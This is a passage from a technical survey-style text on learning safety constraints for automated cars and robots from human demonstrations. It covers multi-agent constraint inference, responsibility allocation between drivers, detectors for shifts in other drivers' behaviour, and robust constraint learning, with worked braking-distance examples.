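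The earlier example shows how this can go wrong. The automated car is 20 metres behind the leader and 8 m/s faster, and it can brake at 6 m/s². If the recorded drivers were cautious and the program learned slopes of 0.5, the rule assumes that the leader won't brake harder than 3 m/s² at this moment. Even if she does the worst the rule allows from then on, almost nine metres of the gap will remain after two seconds, so the situation counts as safe. But if she brakes at 8 m/s², the car hits her after two seconds, even if it brakes fully and immediately.

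With slopes of 1, learned from bolder drivers, the rule would have accounted for braking of up to 10 m/s² at that first moment. Bolder data would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the rule would still have assumed that the leader brakes less hard as the gap shrinks.

When the recorded drivers are cautious, a learned minimum gap tends to be too restrictive, but this rule can be not restrictive enough, because the program assumes that other people are cautious too. A few bold drivers in the data may not help much, because the loss is designed to tolerate outliers, and in a mostly cautious dataset the bold drivers are the outliers.

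### When everyone in the recording has a limit

The gap between two cars depends on both drivers, but most methods for learning constraints attribute it to one driver and treat the other as part of the environment. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) instead infer every agent's constraints together in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*.

They assume that the recorded agents have reached a local Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by making a small permitted change to its own path while the others keep to theirs. Each agent i has a cost Jᵢ, such as the jerkiness of its path, and an unknown constraint gᵢ ≤ 0 that depends on a parameter θ, such as a minimum distance. Leaving out the known constraints and the equations of motion, an equilibrium must satisfy

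∇Jᵢ + λᵢ∇gᵢ = 0, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢgᵢ = 0.

The gradients show how the cost and the constraint change as agent i alters its own path. The multiplier λᵢ measures how strongly the constraint affects the agent's choice of path, and it can be positive only when the agent is exactly at its limit. At an equilibrium, this effect exactly offsets the agent's incentive to take a lower-cost path. The program searches for values of θ that make the conditions hold for every agent in every recording. For many common shapes of constraint, standard optimisation software can find these values quickly. With circular safety zones, the search took 0.03 seconds for two agents and about six seconds for a hundred.

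Several values of θ may fit, so the program classifies a plan as safe only if it satisfies the constraint for every θ that fits, and as unsafe only if it breaks the constraint for all of them. Because the true θ is among those that fit, the resulting safe and unsafe sets are inner approximations that lie entirely inside the true sets. Plans in neither set remain undecided, as with the convex hull of Lindner and colleagues.

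In one simulated example, a single demonstration revealed three sides of a box-shaped forbidden zone around an agent, but not the bottom edge, which was at −4.5. A program that chose a single value consistent with the data put the edge at −3, and its plan violated the true constraint. A planner that stayed within the guaranteed set reproduced the demonstration and was safe.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what can be learned from interactions between agents. Suppose one agent wants to stay at least 1 metre from another, who wants at least 2 metres. In equilibrium, they are never less than 2 metres apart, so no number of recordings of this behaviour would show whether the first agent's limit is 1 metre or 1.5.

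This matters for demonstrators recorded among cautious people. If the surrounding drivers insist on long gaps, the demonstrator never reaches her own limit, and the recordings contain almost no information about it. She might be willing to drive dangerously close or be nearly as careful as they are. The difference would appear only among drivers who tolerate shorter gaps, which is where a car would need an accurate estimate of her limit.

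Treating other agents as moving obstacles can also make the demonstrations look irrational. In a simulation with three quadcopters, the agents had minimum distances of 6, 8 and 9 units. Agent 2, whose limit was 8, came as close as 8 units to Agent 1 but stayed 9 from Agent 3 because of Agent 3's limit. The game-based method recovered all three distances exactly. An earlier single-agent method, which treated Agents 1 and 3 as moving obstacles, could not find a limit for Agent 2 that explained both gaps. If the limit was 9, Agent 2 came too close to Agent 1, and a limit of 8 would not explain why it stayed so far from Agent 3. (The paper gives this explanation with the two cases reversed.) The single-agent method therefore wrongly classified the agents' behavior as suboptimal.

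The earlier result about reward penalties also held in another comparison. An alternative method assumed that agents avoid collisions because their reward includes a penalty for closeness, and it inferred the size of that penalty. In 100 simulated interactions with different starts and goals, its plans broke the true distance limit 36 per cent of the time, while plans based on the learned constraint never broke it.

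The simulated demonstrations were computed equilibria, so they satisfied the main assumption by design. The movements of two real ground robots fit the assumption less exactly, but still gave the program enough information to plan safely. People who keep more distance than they need would be a harder test, because the learned limit could again be too strict. Plans that respected that limit would be safe, but the guarantee for the unsafe set would no longer hold.

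### Barriers learned without a known hazard

Leung and colleagues had to define a collision for their program, whereas Yang and Sibai use inverse constraint learning to infer the constraint from which their filters learn. In their version of the learning loop, the policy combines a reference controller, which heads for the goal and ignores safety, with a filter that corrects the controller's unsafe actions. The finished filter uses a neural network trained as a barrier function.

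A simulated Dubins car using this filter collided in 1.8 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 97.6 per cent. With ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, the car collided in 69 per cent. The results were weaker for a quadrotor that had to avoid the ground, which crashed in 17 per cent of runs with the learned filter, compared with 1.5 per cent with a filter trained on true labels. Part of the difference came from a shortcut that speeds up training, and without it the crash rate fell to 9 per cent.

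All four test tasks had fixed hazards and no other moving agents. Leung and colleagues had already argued that using a learned barrier directly is a poor fit for interactive settings because it leaves out uncertainty about what others will do. The barrier condition in Yang and Sibai's filter includes only the machine's action. In traffic, it would also need a term for the other driver's action, and engineers would again have to decide how bad that action could be.

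### Learning who gives way

The 2022 safety concept makes the automated car do whatever the other driver leaves undone, and Leung and colleagues left a fairer division of the work to later research. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) treats that division as a constraint to be learned from expert demonstrations. Engineers supply the safe set and the barrier function. The program models each agent as pursuing its own unknown goal while doing its share to satisfy the barrier condition, and infers the shares from the demonstrations.

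Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as a person's willingness to depart from what she would otherwise have done. If dᵢ is the action driver i wants and uᵢ the one she takes, two drivers choose the actions that

minimise γ₁(u₁ − d₁)² + γ₂(u₂ − d₂)²

while satisfying the barrier condition. (The full version has two small correction terms.) The weights γ add up to 1, and a driver with a large weight finds it costly to change her plans, so she is less responsible. Suppose two cars must change their accelerations by 4 m/s² between them to avoid a collision. If the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the first driver contributes 3 m/s² and the second only 1.

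To learn the weights, the program predicts what both drivers would do under its current estimate, compares the prediction with the recording and adjusts the estimate. The weights can also depend on the positions of the cars and the layout of the road. But the method requires an assumption about what each driver wanted to do, for example keep her speed. Under that assumption, a cautious driver who was going to slow down anyway will appear to be giving way.

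A single set of weights for each scene can't describe a situation with more than one likely outcome. When two drivers reach a narrow gap together, sometimes one yields and sometimes the other, and an average in which both slow down a little may match neither outcome. In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) therefore learn a probability distribution over the weights. Their model also applies the barrier condition to every pair of cars in a scene, whereas the 2024 method considered only the least safe pair. They report strong predictive performance on INTERACTION, a dataset of real driving.

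These models separate the physics of avoiding a collision from the habits of the people involved. If a car moves to a place with less considerate drivers, the barrier condition can stay the same and only the weights need to change. Until they change, the car may leave too much of the work of avoiding a collision to other drivers. In the example above, an automated car that learned among considerate drivers might contribute 1 m/s² and leave 3 to the other driver. If drivers in the new place contribute only 1, the two cars together fall 2 m/s² short. A distribution over the weights helps only if the recordings included enough drivers who refuse to give way.

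## How can a change in behaviour be detected?

A car that has learned how hard other drivers brake, or how readily they give way, needs to detect when the drivers around it behave differently. Leung and colleagues suggested pairing their safety concept with a detector for unusual behaviour. Several kinds of detector exist, but most measure how unusual a situation is rather than how dangerous it is.

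### Unfamiliar, out of range or unsafe

A detector can look for scenes unlike those in the training data, for people who act outside the range the program learned, or for changes that make the constraint unsafe. The first two kinds of detector can react even when the constraint is still safe. Different lane markings in a new city may set off a detector for unfamiliar scenes, but the learned following gap is still long enough if drivers there brake like the recorded drivers. A driver who pulls away from a traffic light faster than anyone in the recordings is outside the learned range, but this only lengthens the gap between her and the car behind.

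A dangerous change can be much harder to notice. In the earlier motorway example, a follower at 25 m/s needed a gap of 25 metres if the leader braked at no more than 6 m/s². If the leader can brake at 7 m/s², the follower needs 32 metres. Suppose that drivers in a new town brake that hard in one encounter in a thousand and otherwise drive exactly like the recorded ones. There is about a two-in-three chance that 400 encounters will include no such braking. The detector then has no evidence of the change, and a car that keeps a 25-metre gap is always seven metres closer than is safe.

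### Counting actions outside the learned set

The simplest detector counts. Engineers take a set that covered 99 per cent of other drivers' actions in training, such as the control ranges of the previous section, and record how often a driver in the new traffic acts outside it. If nothing has changed, about 4 of 400 independent encounters should fall outside the set. Suppose that 12 do. The chance of 12 or more is

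P(X ≥ 12) = Σₖ₌₁₂⁴⁰⁰ C(400, k) · 0.01ᵏ · 0.99⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.001,

which is strong evidence of a change.

In real traffic, encounters are often not independent. The car may meet the same impatient driver four times in ten minutes, and a wet afternoon affects everyone on the road. If the encounters came in groups of four, with the same result throughout each group, the 400 would count as only 100 independent encounters, with 3 outside the set where 1 was expected. The chance of 3 or more is 0.08 if behaviour has not changed, so this is weak evidence of a change. Engineers can count each driver or each afternoon only once, but then they must wait longer for a result.

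The test also depends on the set covering 99 per cent of ordinary behaviour. If it covers only 98 per cent, 8 encounters should fall outside it, and 12 or more will do so 11 per cent of the time even if behaviour has not changed. Learned sets usually fit their training data better than new data, so engineers should measure coverage on recordings not used in training.

Gentle braking below the learned range counts as much as hard braking above it, so the count doesn't show which way behaviour has changed. Engineers can fix this by counting only the actions that shorten the gap. A harder problem is that repeating the test after every encounter will eventually produce a false alarm by chance.

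### Adding up evidence as it arrives

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, allows for constant checking. It dates from 1954 and keeps a running score:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln( g(eₜ) / f(eₜ) ))

Here eₜ is the latest observation, f(eₜ) is its probability under ordinary conditions and g(eₜ) is its probability after a change. The score rises when g(eₜ) is greater than f(eₜ). It can't fall below zero, so a long period without a change doesn't delay a later alarm. The detector raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

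In the counting example, suppose 1 per cent of encounters fall outside the set before the change and 3 per cent after it. Each encounter outside the set adds 1.10 to the score, and each one inside subtracts 0.02. With a threshold of 4, four outside encounters in a run of about twenty are enough to trigger an alarm. After a real change to 3 per cent, the score rises by only 0.013 per encounter on average, so the alarm takes roughly 300 encounters.

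*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) applies the method to prediction errors, the distances between where a program expected other road users to go and where they went. ("Out-of-distribution" means unlike the training data.) These errors switch between a low and a high level even in ordinary traffic. Between 6 and 42 per cent of errors were at the high level, depending on the dataset and the prediction program. A single threshold therefore gives too many false alarms in a busy city centre or reacts too slowly on an empty motorway. Guo and Su's detector estimates the current level from the latest error and uses a separate threshold for each level.

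To measure the detection delay, the researchers needed to know exactly when the change began, so they altered recorded paths from a chosen moment, keeping them physically possible for a vehicle. The detector took 8.2 time steps to react when it was given the exact distribution of errors after the change, and 12.4 when it was given no information about that distribution. The false-alarm rate was about 3.5 per cent in both cases. The whole calculation took 5 milliseconds, compared with 39 milliseconds for an ensemble of prediction programs.

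A year later, Guo and Su (2026) removed the need to describe the change in advance. The detector in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* compares pairs of consecutive errors with pairs from ordinary driving, so it can react if the errors start to switch levels more often, even if the levels stay the same. The paper also shows that as the alarm threshold rises, the limit on the delay grows in proportion, while the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially. Engineers can therefore prevent many false alarms by accepting a somewhat longer delay.

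The shifts in this test were small. Moving the recorded positions by half a metre on average raised the prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. Guo and Su call such failures silent, because the predicted paths still look plausible and the program's own estimate of its uncertainty does not rise. Their detector did better than the five others they compared it with:

| Traffic | AUROC | Ordinary driving wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of shifts |
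|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.93 | 24% |
| Mixed urban | 0.89 | 31% |
| Dense, unstructured urban | 0.84 | 39% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen shifted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column matters more to a passenger than the high AUROC of 0.93. If one in a hundred stretches of motorway driving involves a shift, a detector with this setting gives about 25 false alarms for each genuine one. The 2025 detector had a similar weakness. Its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, was 0.11 with one prediction program and 0.20 with another.

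The detection delays in the 2026 paper are hard to interpret. In one comparison, the worst-case average is 17.5 time steps, although the detector checks for a shift only at the end of each block of 50 steps. The new detector was 15 to 35 per cent faster in the comparison between methods, which is more informative.

Neither paper tests people who really changed their behaviour. The altered paths stand in for events such as sudden cut-ins, and drivers who start to brake harder may produce a different pattern of errors. Detection also has a delay that no threshold can remove, because the program can't compute the full error of a three-second prediction until three seconds have passed.

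### Losing confidence in the model of one person

Counts and running scores can describe the traffic as a whole, but a car that is about to merge needs to know about the driver beside it. Suppose its program has two models of her. One predicts that she will give way 90 per cent of the time, the other 50 per cent, and the program starts with a probability of 0.80 for the considerate model. She then refuses to give way twice. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the considerate model becomes

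0.80 × 0.1² / (0.80 × 0.1² + 0.20 × 0.5²) = 0.008 / 0.058 = 0.14.

The program's estimate of the chance that she will give way next time falls from 0.82 to 0.56, so the car should leave more room.

Two observations are enough here because the starting probability was moderate. If she had first given way twenty times, it would take nine refusals to bring the probability of the considerate model below one half. A person who changes after a long period of predictable behaviour could therefore act dangerously for some time before the program responds. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) deals with this by moving the probabilities slightly back towards equality before each new observation, so that old evidence gradually loses weight.

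One method uses a single Boltzmann model of a person heading for a presumed goal, and treats the parameter β as a measure of confidence in that model. When β is near zero, the model makes all actions almost equally likely. The program assigns probabilities to about ten values of β and updates them after each step the person takes. If she leaves the expected path, low values become more probable, the region where she might go next grows, and the robot plans a wider path around her.

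Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. In one set, people stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the program's map. With adjustable confidence, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its goal sooner than with fixed high or low confidence. In another set, people walked to a place that was not on the program's list of goals. All three versions then had similar minimum distances from people, but the adjustable one was several seconds faster.

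*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to the reachability game. Its program uses the last two seconds of driving to estimate whether the other driver is leading or following, and how well the model describes her. It discards future paths with a probability below 0.001 and takes the range of steering and braking in those that remain. It then looks up the backward reachable tube for that range. When confidence in the model falls, fewer paths are improbable enough to discard, so the tube grows back towards the one for everything the driver could physically do.

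They simulated 20 interactions with each of three kinds of driver. The override rate measures how often the safety controller took over. At a roundabout, the rates were:

| Other driver | Worst-case tube | Adjustable tube |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as the model predicts | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Behaves as predicted, with mistakes | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, does not react to the car | 42.1 | 41.7 |

The car had no collisions when using either tube. When the researchers removed the confidence estimate and made the program rely fully on its model, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25 per cent of runs. This is good evidence that the confidence estimate matters, although 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent.

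The method has two weaknesses that matter for driving. Confidence measures how well the model fits, so a pedestrian who wanders away from the robot lowers it as much as one who wanders towards it. Even at the lowest confidence, the predictions cover only the actions in the model. Fisac and colleagues' model included only standing still and walking at about one metre per second, so someone who broke into a run could leave even the widest predicted region.

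Evidence of a change can also come too late. In the earlier example of a car 30 metres behind a leader who brakes at 8 m/s², evidence from the braking itself doesn't leave enough time to respond, however quickly the program processes it. The program's confidence in its model must already have fallen, perhaps because the leader braked late for a previous queue, and the program must have used the time to drop back. If she drove exactly as the model predicted until the emergency, the program's confidence would be highest just before it.

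Later versions extend the method to several people at once and to cars. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) keeps a separate confidence for each person, so one person walking erratically doesn't make the robot more cautious around everyone else. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies the update to vehicles and suggests that five confidence levels and the two previous time steps can be enough.

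The computation used to be so slow that robots had to move slowly too, and researchers had demonstrated it with at most two people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) largely remove this limit in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their program represents possible futures as many particles and moves them all at once on a graphics processor. It makes 125 predictions per second, about 300 times faster than the equivalent calculation on an ordinary processor, and they tested it on a real robot among several people. The robot can now react almost as soon as there is evidence of a change, but it must still wait for that evidence, because a person reveals very little about her intentions in the eight milliseconds between predictions.

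### Disagreement among several models

A program may also detect that it is out of its depth by comparing several models trained on the same task. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) train an ensemble of models, each on a different random sample of the demonstrations. Each model rates how likely a demonstrator would be to drive a proposed path, and the detector measures the variance of the ratings:

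u(y) = Var[ log qₖ(y | x) ]

Here y is the path, x is the scene and qₖ is the k-th model. In a familiar scene, three models might give log ratings of −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1, a variance of less than 0.01. In an unfamiliar scene, they might give −2, −4 and −9, a variance of 8.7. The models extrapolate differently there because the training data did not determine what they should predict.

The method, called robust imitative planning, also uses the ensemble to choose a path. Its most cautious version judges each path by the lowest rating any model gives it and picks the path that scores best, so one model's low rating can rule out a path that the others rate highly. If the models' ratings differ too much, the car can ask a human driver to take over and then learn from what she does.

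Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in a driving simulator. They trained each method on demonstrations from one simulated town, then tested it on roundabouts, hills and unusual turns that the town did not contain. The cautious version, which used an ensemble of models, completed 42 per cent of the roundabout runs, compared with 20 per cent for an earlier method that used a single model. They also collected 50 crashes for each method and measured its uncertainty four seconds before impact, which is enough time to brake or hand over control. Disagreement among the ensemble's models was a useful warning of a crash, but the single model's rating of its own path was not.

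CARNOVEL changes the roads rather than the people, and ensemble detection looks weaker on newer evidence. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) compares detectors on a large set of real recordings, with new cities and weather in the test data. The ensemble methods had an AUROC of 51 to 53 per cent, which is close to guessing, and five models did no better than one.

Ensembles are less trustworthy when the recorded drivers were cautious, because all the models learn from the same people. If nobody in the recordings braked hard, every model may predict gentle braking, and their predictions will agree until somebody brakes hard. Random sampling of the demonstrations can't add behaviour that none of them contain.

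De Vita and colleagues propose a different detector that works with a single prediction program and leaves its predictions unchanged. They train an extra component to take the first half of the path a vehicle has already driven and predict the second half, so the detector doesn't have to wait to see what the vehicle does next. The detector then computes a gradient, which measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit what the driver did. A large gradient suggests an unfamiliar case. On the recordings from new cities and weather, this method reached an AUROC of 71 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the prediction error.

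They also tested changes in behaviour by removing certain manoeuvres from another dataset's training data. The AUROC was 70 per cent for left turns, 71 for right turns and 79 for fast driving. But the scores were unstable between training runs, and unfamiliar manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of what the method predicts. An engineer who did not already know which cases were unfamiliar could easily set the detector to flag the familiar ones instead.

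The best results came from a driving simulator, where the detector had to predict collisions one second ahead. Its AUROC was 96 per cent at intersections and roundabouts and 99.9 per cent at merges. The car was driven by a learned program, so the test shows that the detector can recognise driving that is about to end in a crash, whatever the cause. One second is also very little warning, since a car that brakes at 6 m/s² from the instant of the alarm will slow by only 6 m/s in that time.

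### Measuring performance instead of strangeness

A detector would raise fewer alarms about harmless novelty if it reacted only to changes that make the machine perform worse. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) designed such a detector in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They first train a robot in a way that gives an upper limit on its average cost under the training conditions, with a stated confidence such as 99 per cent. The cost of each trial lies between 0 and 1. If the robot's average cost in new conditions is well above the limit, the conditions have probably changed for the worse.

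Let C̄ be the upper limit, C the average cost over n new trials and τ the amount by which C exceeds C̄. If conditions are no worse than in training, the chance of an average cost this high is at most

exp(−2nτ²).

A robot arm that had learned to pick up mugs had an average cost limit of 0.1 per attempt, with each failed attempt costing 1. If it fails three times in a row with new objects, its average cost is 1, which exceeds the limit by τ = 0.9. The chance of this happening if the arm still meets its limit is at most 0.008. In experiments that replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector needed four attempts to detect the change in simulation and three with a real arm.

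A second version of the detector lets engineers set maximum rates for false alarms (5 per cent in these tests) and for wrongly declaring conditions normal. It returns "unknown" when there is too little evidence for either conclusion. (The paper also describes the 5 per cent as the chance that a given alarm is false, which is a different quantity that depends on how common real shifts are.) In tests with a simulated drone that had to avoid obstacles, the detector never mistook harder surroundings for normal ones or the reverse. Unlike two standard detectors, it gave no alarms for changes that did not affect the drone's flight.

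The guarantee requires independent trials, which are easier to arrange for a robot arm than for a car in continuous traffic. The guarantee is also weak when failures are rare. For example, suppose a car with a cost limit of 0.01 has a near miss in 12 of 400 encounters. If its true rate were at the limit, the formula puts the chance of at least 12 near misses at no more than 0.73, while an exact calculation gives about 0.001. The formula has to hold for any kind of cost, so it ignores the fact that near misses are normally rare. At the same rate of near misses, the car would need about 3,700 encounters to bring the bound below 0.05.

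It is better to detect that a following distance is too short before it causes a crash. The drone's cost partly makes this possible, because it starts to rise when the drone comes within a set distance of an obstacle (half a metre in the main tests) and reaches 1 only on contact. A car's cost could similarly rise as its braking margin shrinks. If other drivers began to cut in more often, the average cost would then go up well before anyone crashed.

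This would still miss the drivers who brake at 7 m/s² once in a thousand encounters, because the margin depends on the car's assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake. At twenty encounters a day, a single car might go months before recording its first example, while a thousand cars would record about twenty a day. An operator who pooled their data could correct the assumption for all of them.

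## Can constraints be learned so that they withstand different agents?

A detector can warn of a change in drivers' behavior only after it happens, and the car keeps using the old constraint until someone corrects it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn constraints that still work after some change, without correction. The program can assume during learning that conditions may be worse than in the recordings, or engineers can record people in more varied conditions.

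Small changes in behaviour can do a lot of harm, as a standard bound shows. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and new traffic changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most ε. If the car keeps its old policy π, its total cost changes by at most

|J_new(π, c) − J_old(π, c)| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.001, the limit is 9.9, compared with the threshold of 2 in the example that introduced soft constraints. If the new traffic adds a 0.001 chance per step that the car gets permanently stuck in a dangerous position, the total cost rises by 9.0, close to the limit. If the car can get out after five steps, the total rises by only about 0.5. Other drivers determine ε, but the car can drive in a way that leaves it room to recover.

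### Bad luck and missing data

*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty about whether an action is safe. The world may be random, so that the same manoeuvre sometimes ends well and sometimes badly (aleatoric uncertainty), or the program may have been trained on too few recordings of similar situations (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only the second kind, so the paper's algorithm, UAICRL, treats the two separately.

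To deal with randomness, the algorithm limits the average cost of the worst journeys, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), instead of the average over all journeys. In the earlier example, a car that drove too close on one journey in five, at a cost of 9.6 each time, stayed within its threshold of 2 on average. But its average over the worst quarter of journeys is 0.2 × 9.6 / 0.25 = 7.7, so the stricter limit would make it drive more carefully.

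Xu and Liu use this measure against noise, but its definition implies some protection against different drivers too:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over ζ of E[ζZ], with 0 ≤ ζ ≤ 1/α and E[ζ] = 1

Here Z is the total cost of a journey, α is the share of journeys that counts as the worst, and ζ makes some journeys more likely and others less, as new traffic does. A policy that meets the limit at α = 0.25 will therefore keep its ordinary average cost within the threshold as long as new traffic makes no kind of journey more than four times as likely. If hard stops became twenty times as common, α would have to be 0.05 or lower. No value of α protects against behaviour that never occurred in training.

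Like the ensemble detectors, the program uses disagreement to find where data is missing, but it compares many runs of one network, each with random parts switched off. Suppose every run gives a probability of 0.5 that a 30-metre gap is allowed. The runs agree, so the case is borderline. If half the runs give 0.05 and half give 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests missing data. The program measures disagreement by subtracting the average entropy of the individual answers from the entropy of their average, which gives 0 bits in the first case and about 0.7 in the second.

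The program then fills the gaps with artificial journeys. It trains one generator on the demonstrators' journeys and labels the output as allowed, and trains another on the machine's own journeys and labels that output as forbidden. In a grid world, this removed some needless prohibitions that an earlier method had learned from a small set of demonstrations. But nobody has driven the artificial journeys, so the label "allowed" is a guess based on their resemblance to the demonstrators' journeys. A generator trained on people who stay 45 metres back is also unlikely to produce a journey at 30 metres.

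Xu and Liu tested the method in three grids where a random action replaced the agent's own in 1 per cent of steps. These are the shares of journeys that broke the true constraint:

| Method | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues | 53% | 33% | 63% |
| Version that models missing data only | 35% | 33% | 45% |
| UAICRL | 13% | 9% | 34% |

The improvement is large, but the method is still far from safe, since it breaks the constraint on a third of journeys in one grid. On the motorway task from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, where the constraint was a speed limit, UAICRL earned the highest reward with a fairly low violation rate. A rival method broke the limit less often but drove too cautiously to earn much. The researchers added noise to the car's own actions while the other cars followed their recorded paths, so the experiment tested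 noisy control of the car rather than unfamiliar drivers.

### An opponent in the training loop

A program can prepare for unfamiliar behaviour by training against an opponent. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) described the underlying problem for agents that already know their constraints. An agent may satisfy them where it trained and break them in a slightly different environment, an effect that the paper's authors believed nobody had yet investigated. In a robust version of the CMDP, the program considers a whole set 𝒫 of transition models and prepares for the worst of them:

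maximise min over P in 𝒫 of J_P(π, r)

subject to max over P in 𝒫 of J_P(π, c) ≤ ξ.

Xu and Liu applied this idea to learned constraints in a second paper, *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024). They show that a mismatch between the training environment and the one where the machine is used can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Their algorithm, AR-ICRL, adds an opponent to the usual learning loop, a second policy whose interference simulates the mismatch. The machine learns a policy that withstands this interference in a Markov game, where both players' actions affect the next state. The program then adjusts the constraint so that the machine's policy matches the demonstrations. This works both for demonstrators who always take the best permitted action and for those who only favour better actions. The method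 was effective in discrete and continuous test environments.

In the motorway example, an opponent should let the program learn a narrower constraint. Suppose the demonstrators kept 25 metres behind the car in front because it sometimes braked at 6 m/s², but in the training simulator it never brakes harder than 3 m/s². Without an opponent, a car that avoids only collisions can follow at 3 metres. No demonstrator drove that close, so the program has to forbid every gap below 25 metres. If an opponent can make the car in front brake at 6 m/s², the following car keeps 25 metres to avoid a collision, and the program needs to forbid only collisions.

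Assuming an opponent accounts for part of the demonstrators' caution, so the learned constraint forbids less. This is useful if the car also plans for hard braking, but dangerous if engineers use the constraint alone as a filter, because the car could then follow at 3 metres. Engineers also have to decide how strong to make the opponent. If drivers keep 45 metres because they like space, an opponent that makes lead cars brake at 9.7 m/s² would explain their behaviour just as well.

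How closely such an opponent resembles an aggressive driver depends on what it controls. In a common design, it acts through the machine's own controls, for example by replacing the machine's action at some steps. Suppose the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower at 6, so the closing speed grows by 2 m/s every second. If the leader brakes at 6 instead, an opponent can produce the same closing speed by weakening the follower's brakes to 4. But a car with weaker brakes also needs more road to stop, so the program would require a gap of 51 metres, when 38 is enough for the leader that brakes at 8.

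The same opponent is too weak in other situations. It acts only through the follower's own controls, so it cannot make another car cut in from the next lane. A driver can also brake hard for two seconds, but if the opponent can act on only a random tenth of the steps, and there are ten steps per second, the chance that it acts throughout a given two-second period is 10⁻²⁰.

An aggressive driver wants to get somewhere quickly and would rather not crash, whereas the opponent only tries to make the machine fail. A constraint learned against the opponent could therefore be too strict around drivers who are merely impatient and still allow a crash when someone cuts in. Engineers can reduce both errors by letting the opponent control the other cars within limits taken from real driving, but then they need recordings of aggressive drivers to set those limits.

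### Recordings from mixed groups of drivers

Recording a wider range of people can correct some of the errors that come from recording only cautious ones. In their survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish recordings of people who pursue different goals under the same constraint from recordings of groups that obey different constraints.

Shah and colleagues assume that groups with different preferences share the same constraint. Their program sorts unlabelled journeys into these groups. After each round of sorting, it forbids the states whose removal best explains the journeys of all the groups together.

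Like Scobee and Sastry's method, this one can forbid only states that no demonstrator visited. A single brisk driver can therefore rule out a needlessly long minimum gap, but a single reckless driver can also rule out a necessary one.

The survey describes a 2023 method by Qiao and colleagues that infers a separate constraint for each type of driver. It learns which states and actions are typical of each type and assigns every journey to the type that fits it best. On the motorway, it might find a minimum gap of 45 metres for one group and 25 for another. Engineers then have to choose between the two without knowing why the cautious group stays further back.

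Both approaches sort people by their own behaviour and treat the surrounding agents as background. This can go wrong if people behave differently because of the traffic around them. Suppose the same drivers keep 25 metres back when the driver ahead is gentle and 38 metres back when the driver ahead is rough. A method that assumes a shared constraint will allow 25 metres everywhere, because someone drove safely at that distance. Engineers who mix recordings from different places should therefore label the traffic as well as the driver.

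### Keeping only what every constraint forbids

Qadri and colleagues propose to use differences in the surroundings deliberately. A program would learn one constraint under each set of dynamics and keep only the states that all the constraints forbid. If each constraint is a backward reachable tube, then

F ⊆ BRT₁(F) ∩ BRT₂(F) ∩ … ⊆ BRTᵢ(F) for every i.

The intersection always contains the failure set F, because a collision counts as a failure in any traffic. Any other state drops out if the car can avoid a collision from it in at least one environment, so the intersection shrinks towards F as the environments become more varied.

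Take a dry road with leaders that brake at up to 8 m/s², and a wet road with leaders that brake at no more than 3. The follower drives at 25 m/s, reacts after one second and can brake at 6 m/s² on the dry road but only 4 on the wet one. The table gives the shortest safe distance to a leader at the same speed and to a car that is already standing still:

| Constraint | Leader at the same speed | Stationary car |
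|---|---|---|
| Dry road, leaders brake at up to 8 m/s² | 38 m | 77 m |
| Wet road, leaders brake at up to 3 m/s² | 6 m | 103 m |
| Forbidden in both (intersection) | 6 m | 77 m |
| Forbidden in either (union) | 38 m | 103 m |
| Actually needed on a wet road with leaders that brake at 8 m/s² | 64 m | 103 m |

The intersection is closer to the failure set than either of the original constraints. For a planner, this is an advantage. If S is the learned set and the planner knows the new dynamics, it recovers the correct limit whenever

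F ⊆ S ⊆ BRT_new(F).

A smaller S meets this condition in more kinds of traffic, including calmer traffic where a constraint learned on a single road would be too strict.

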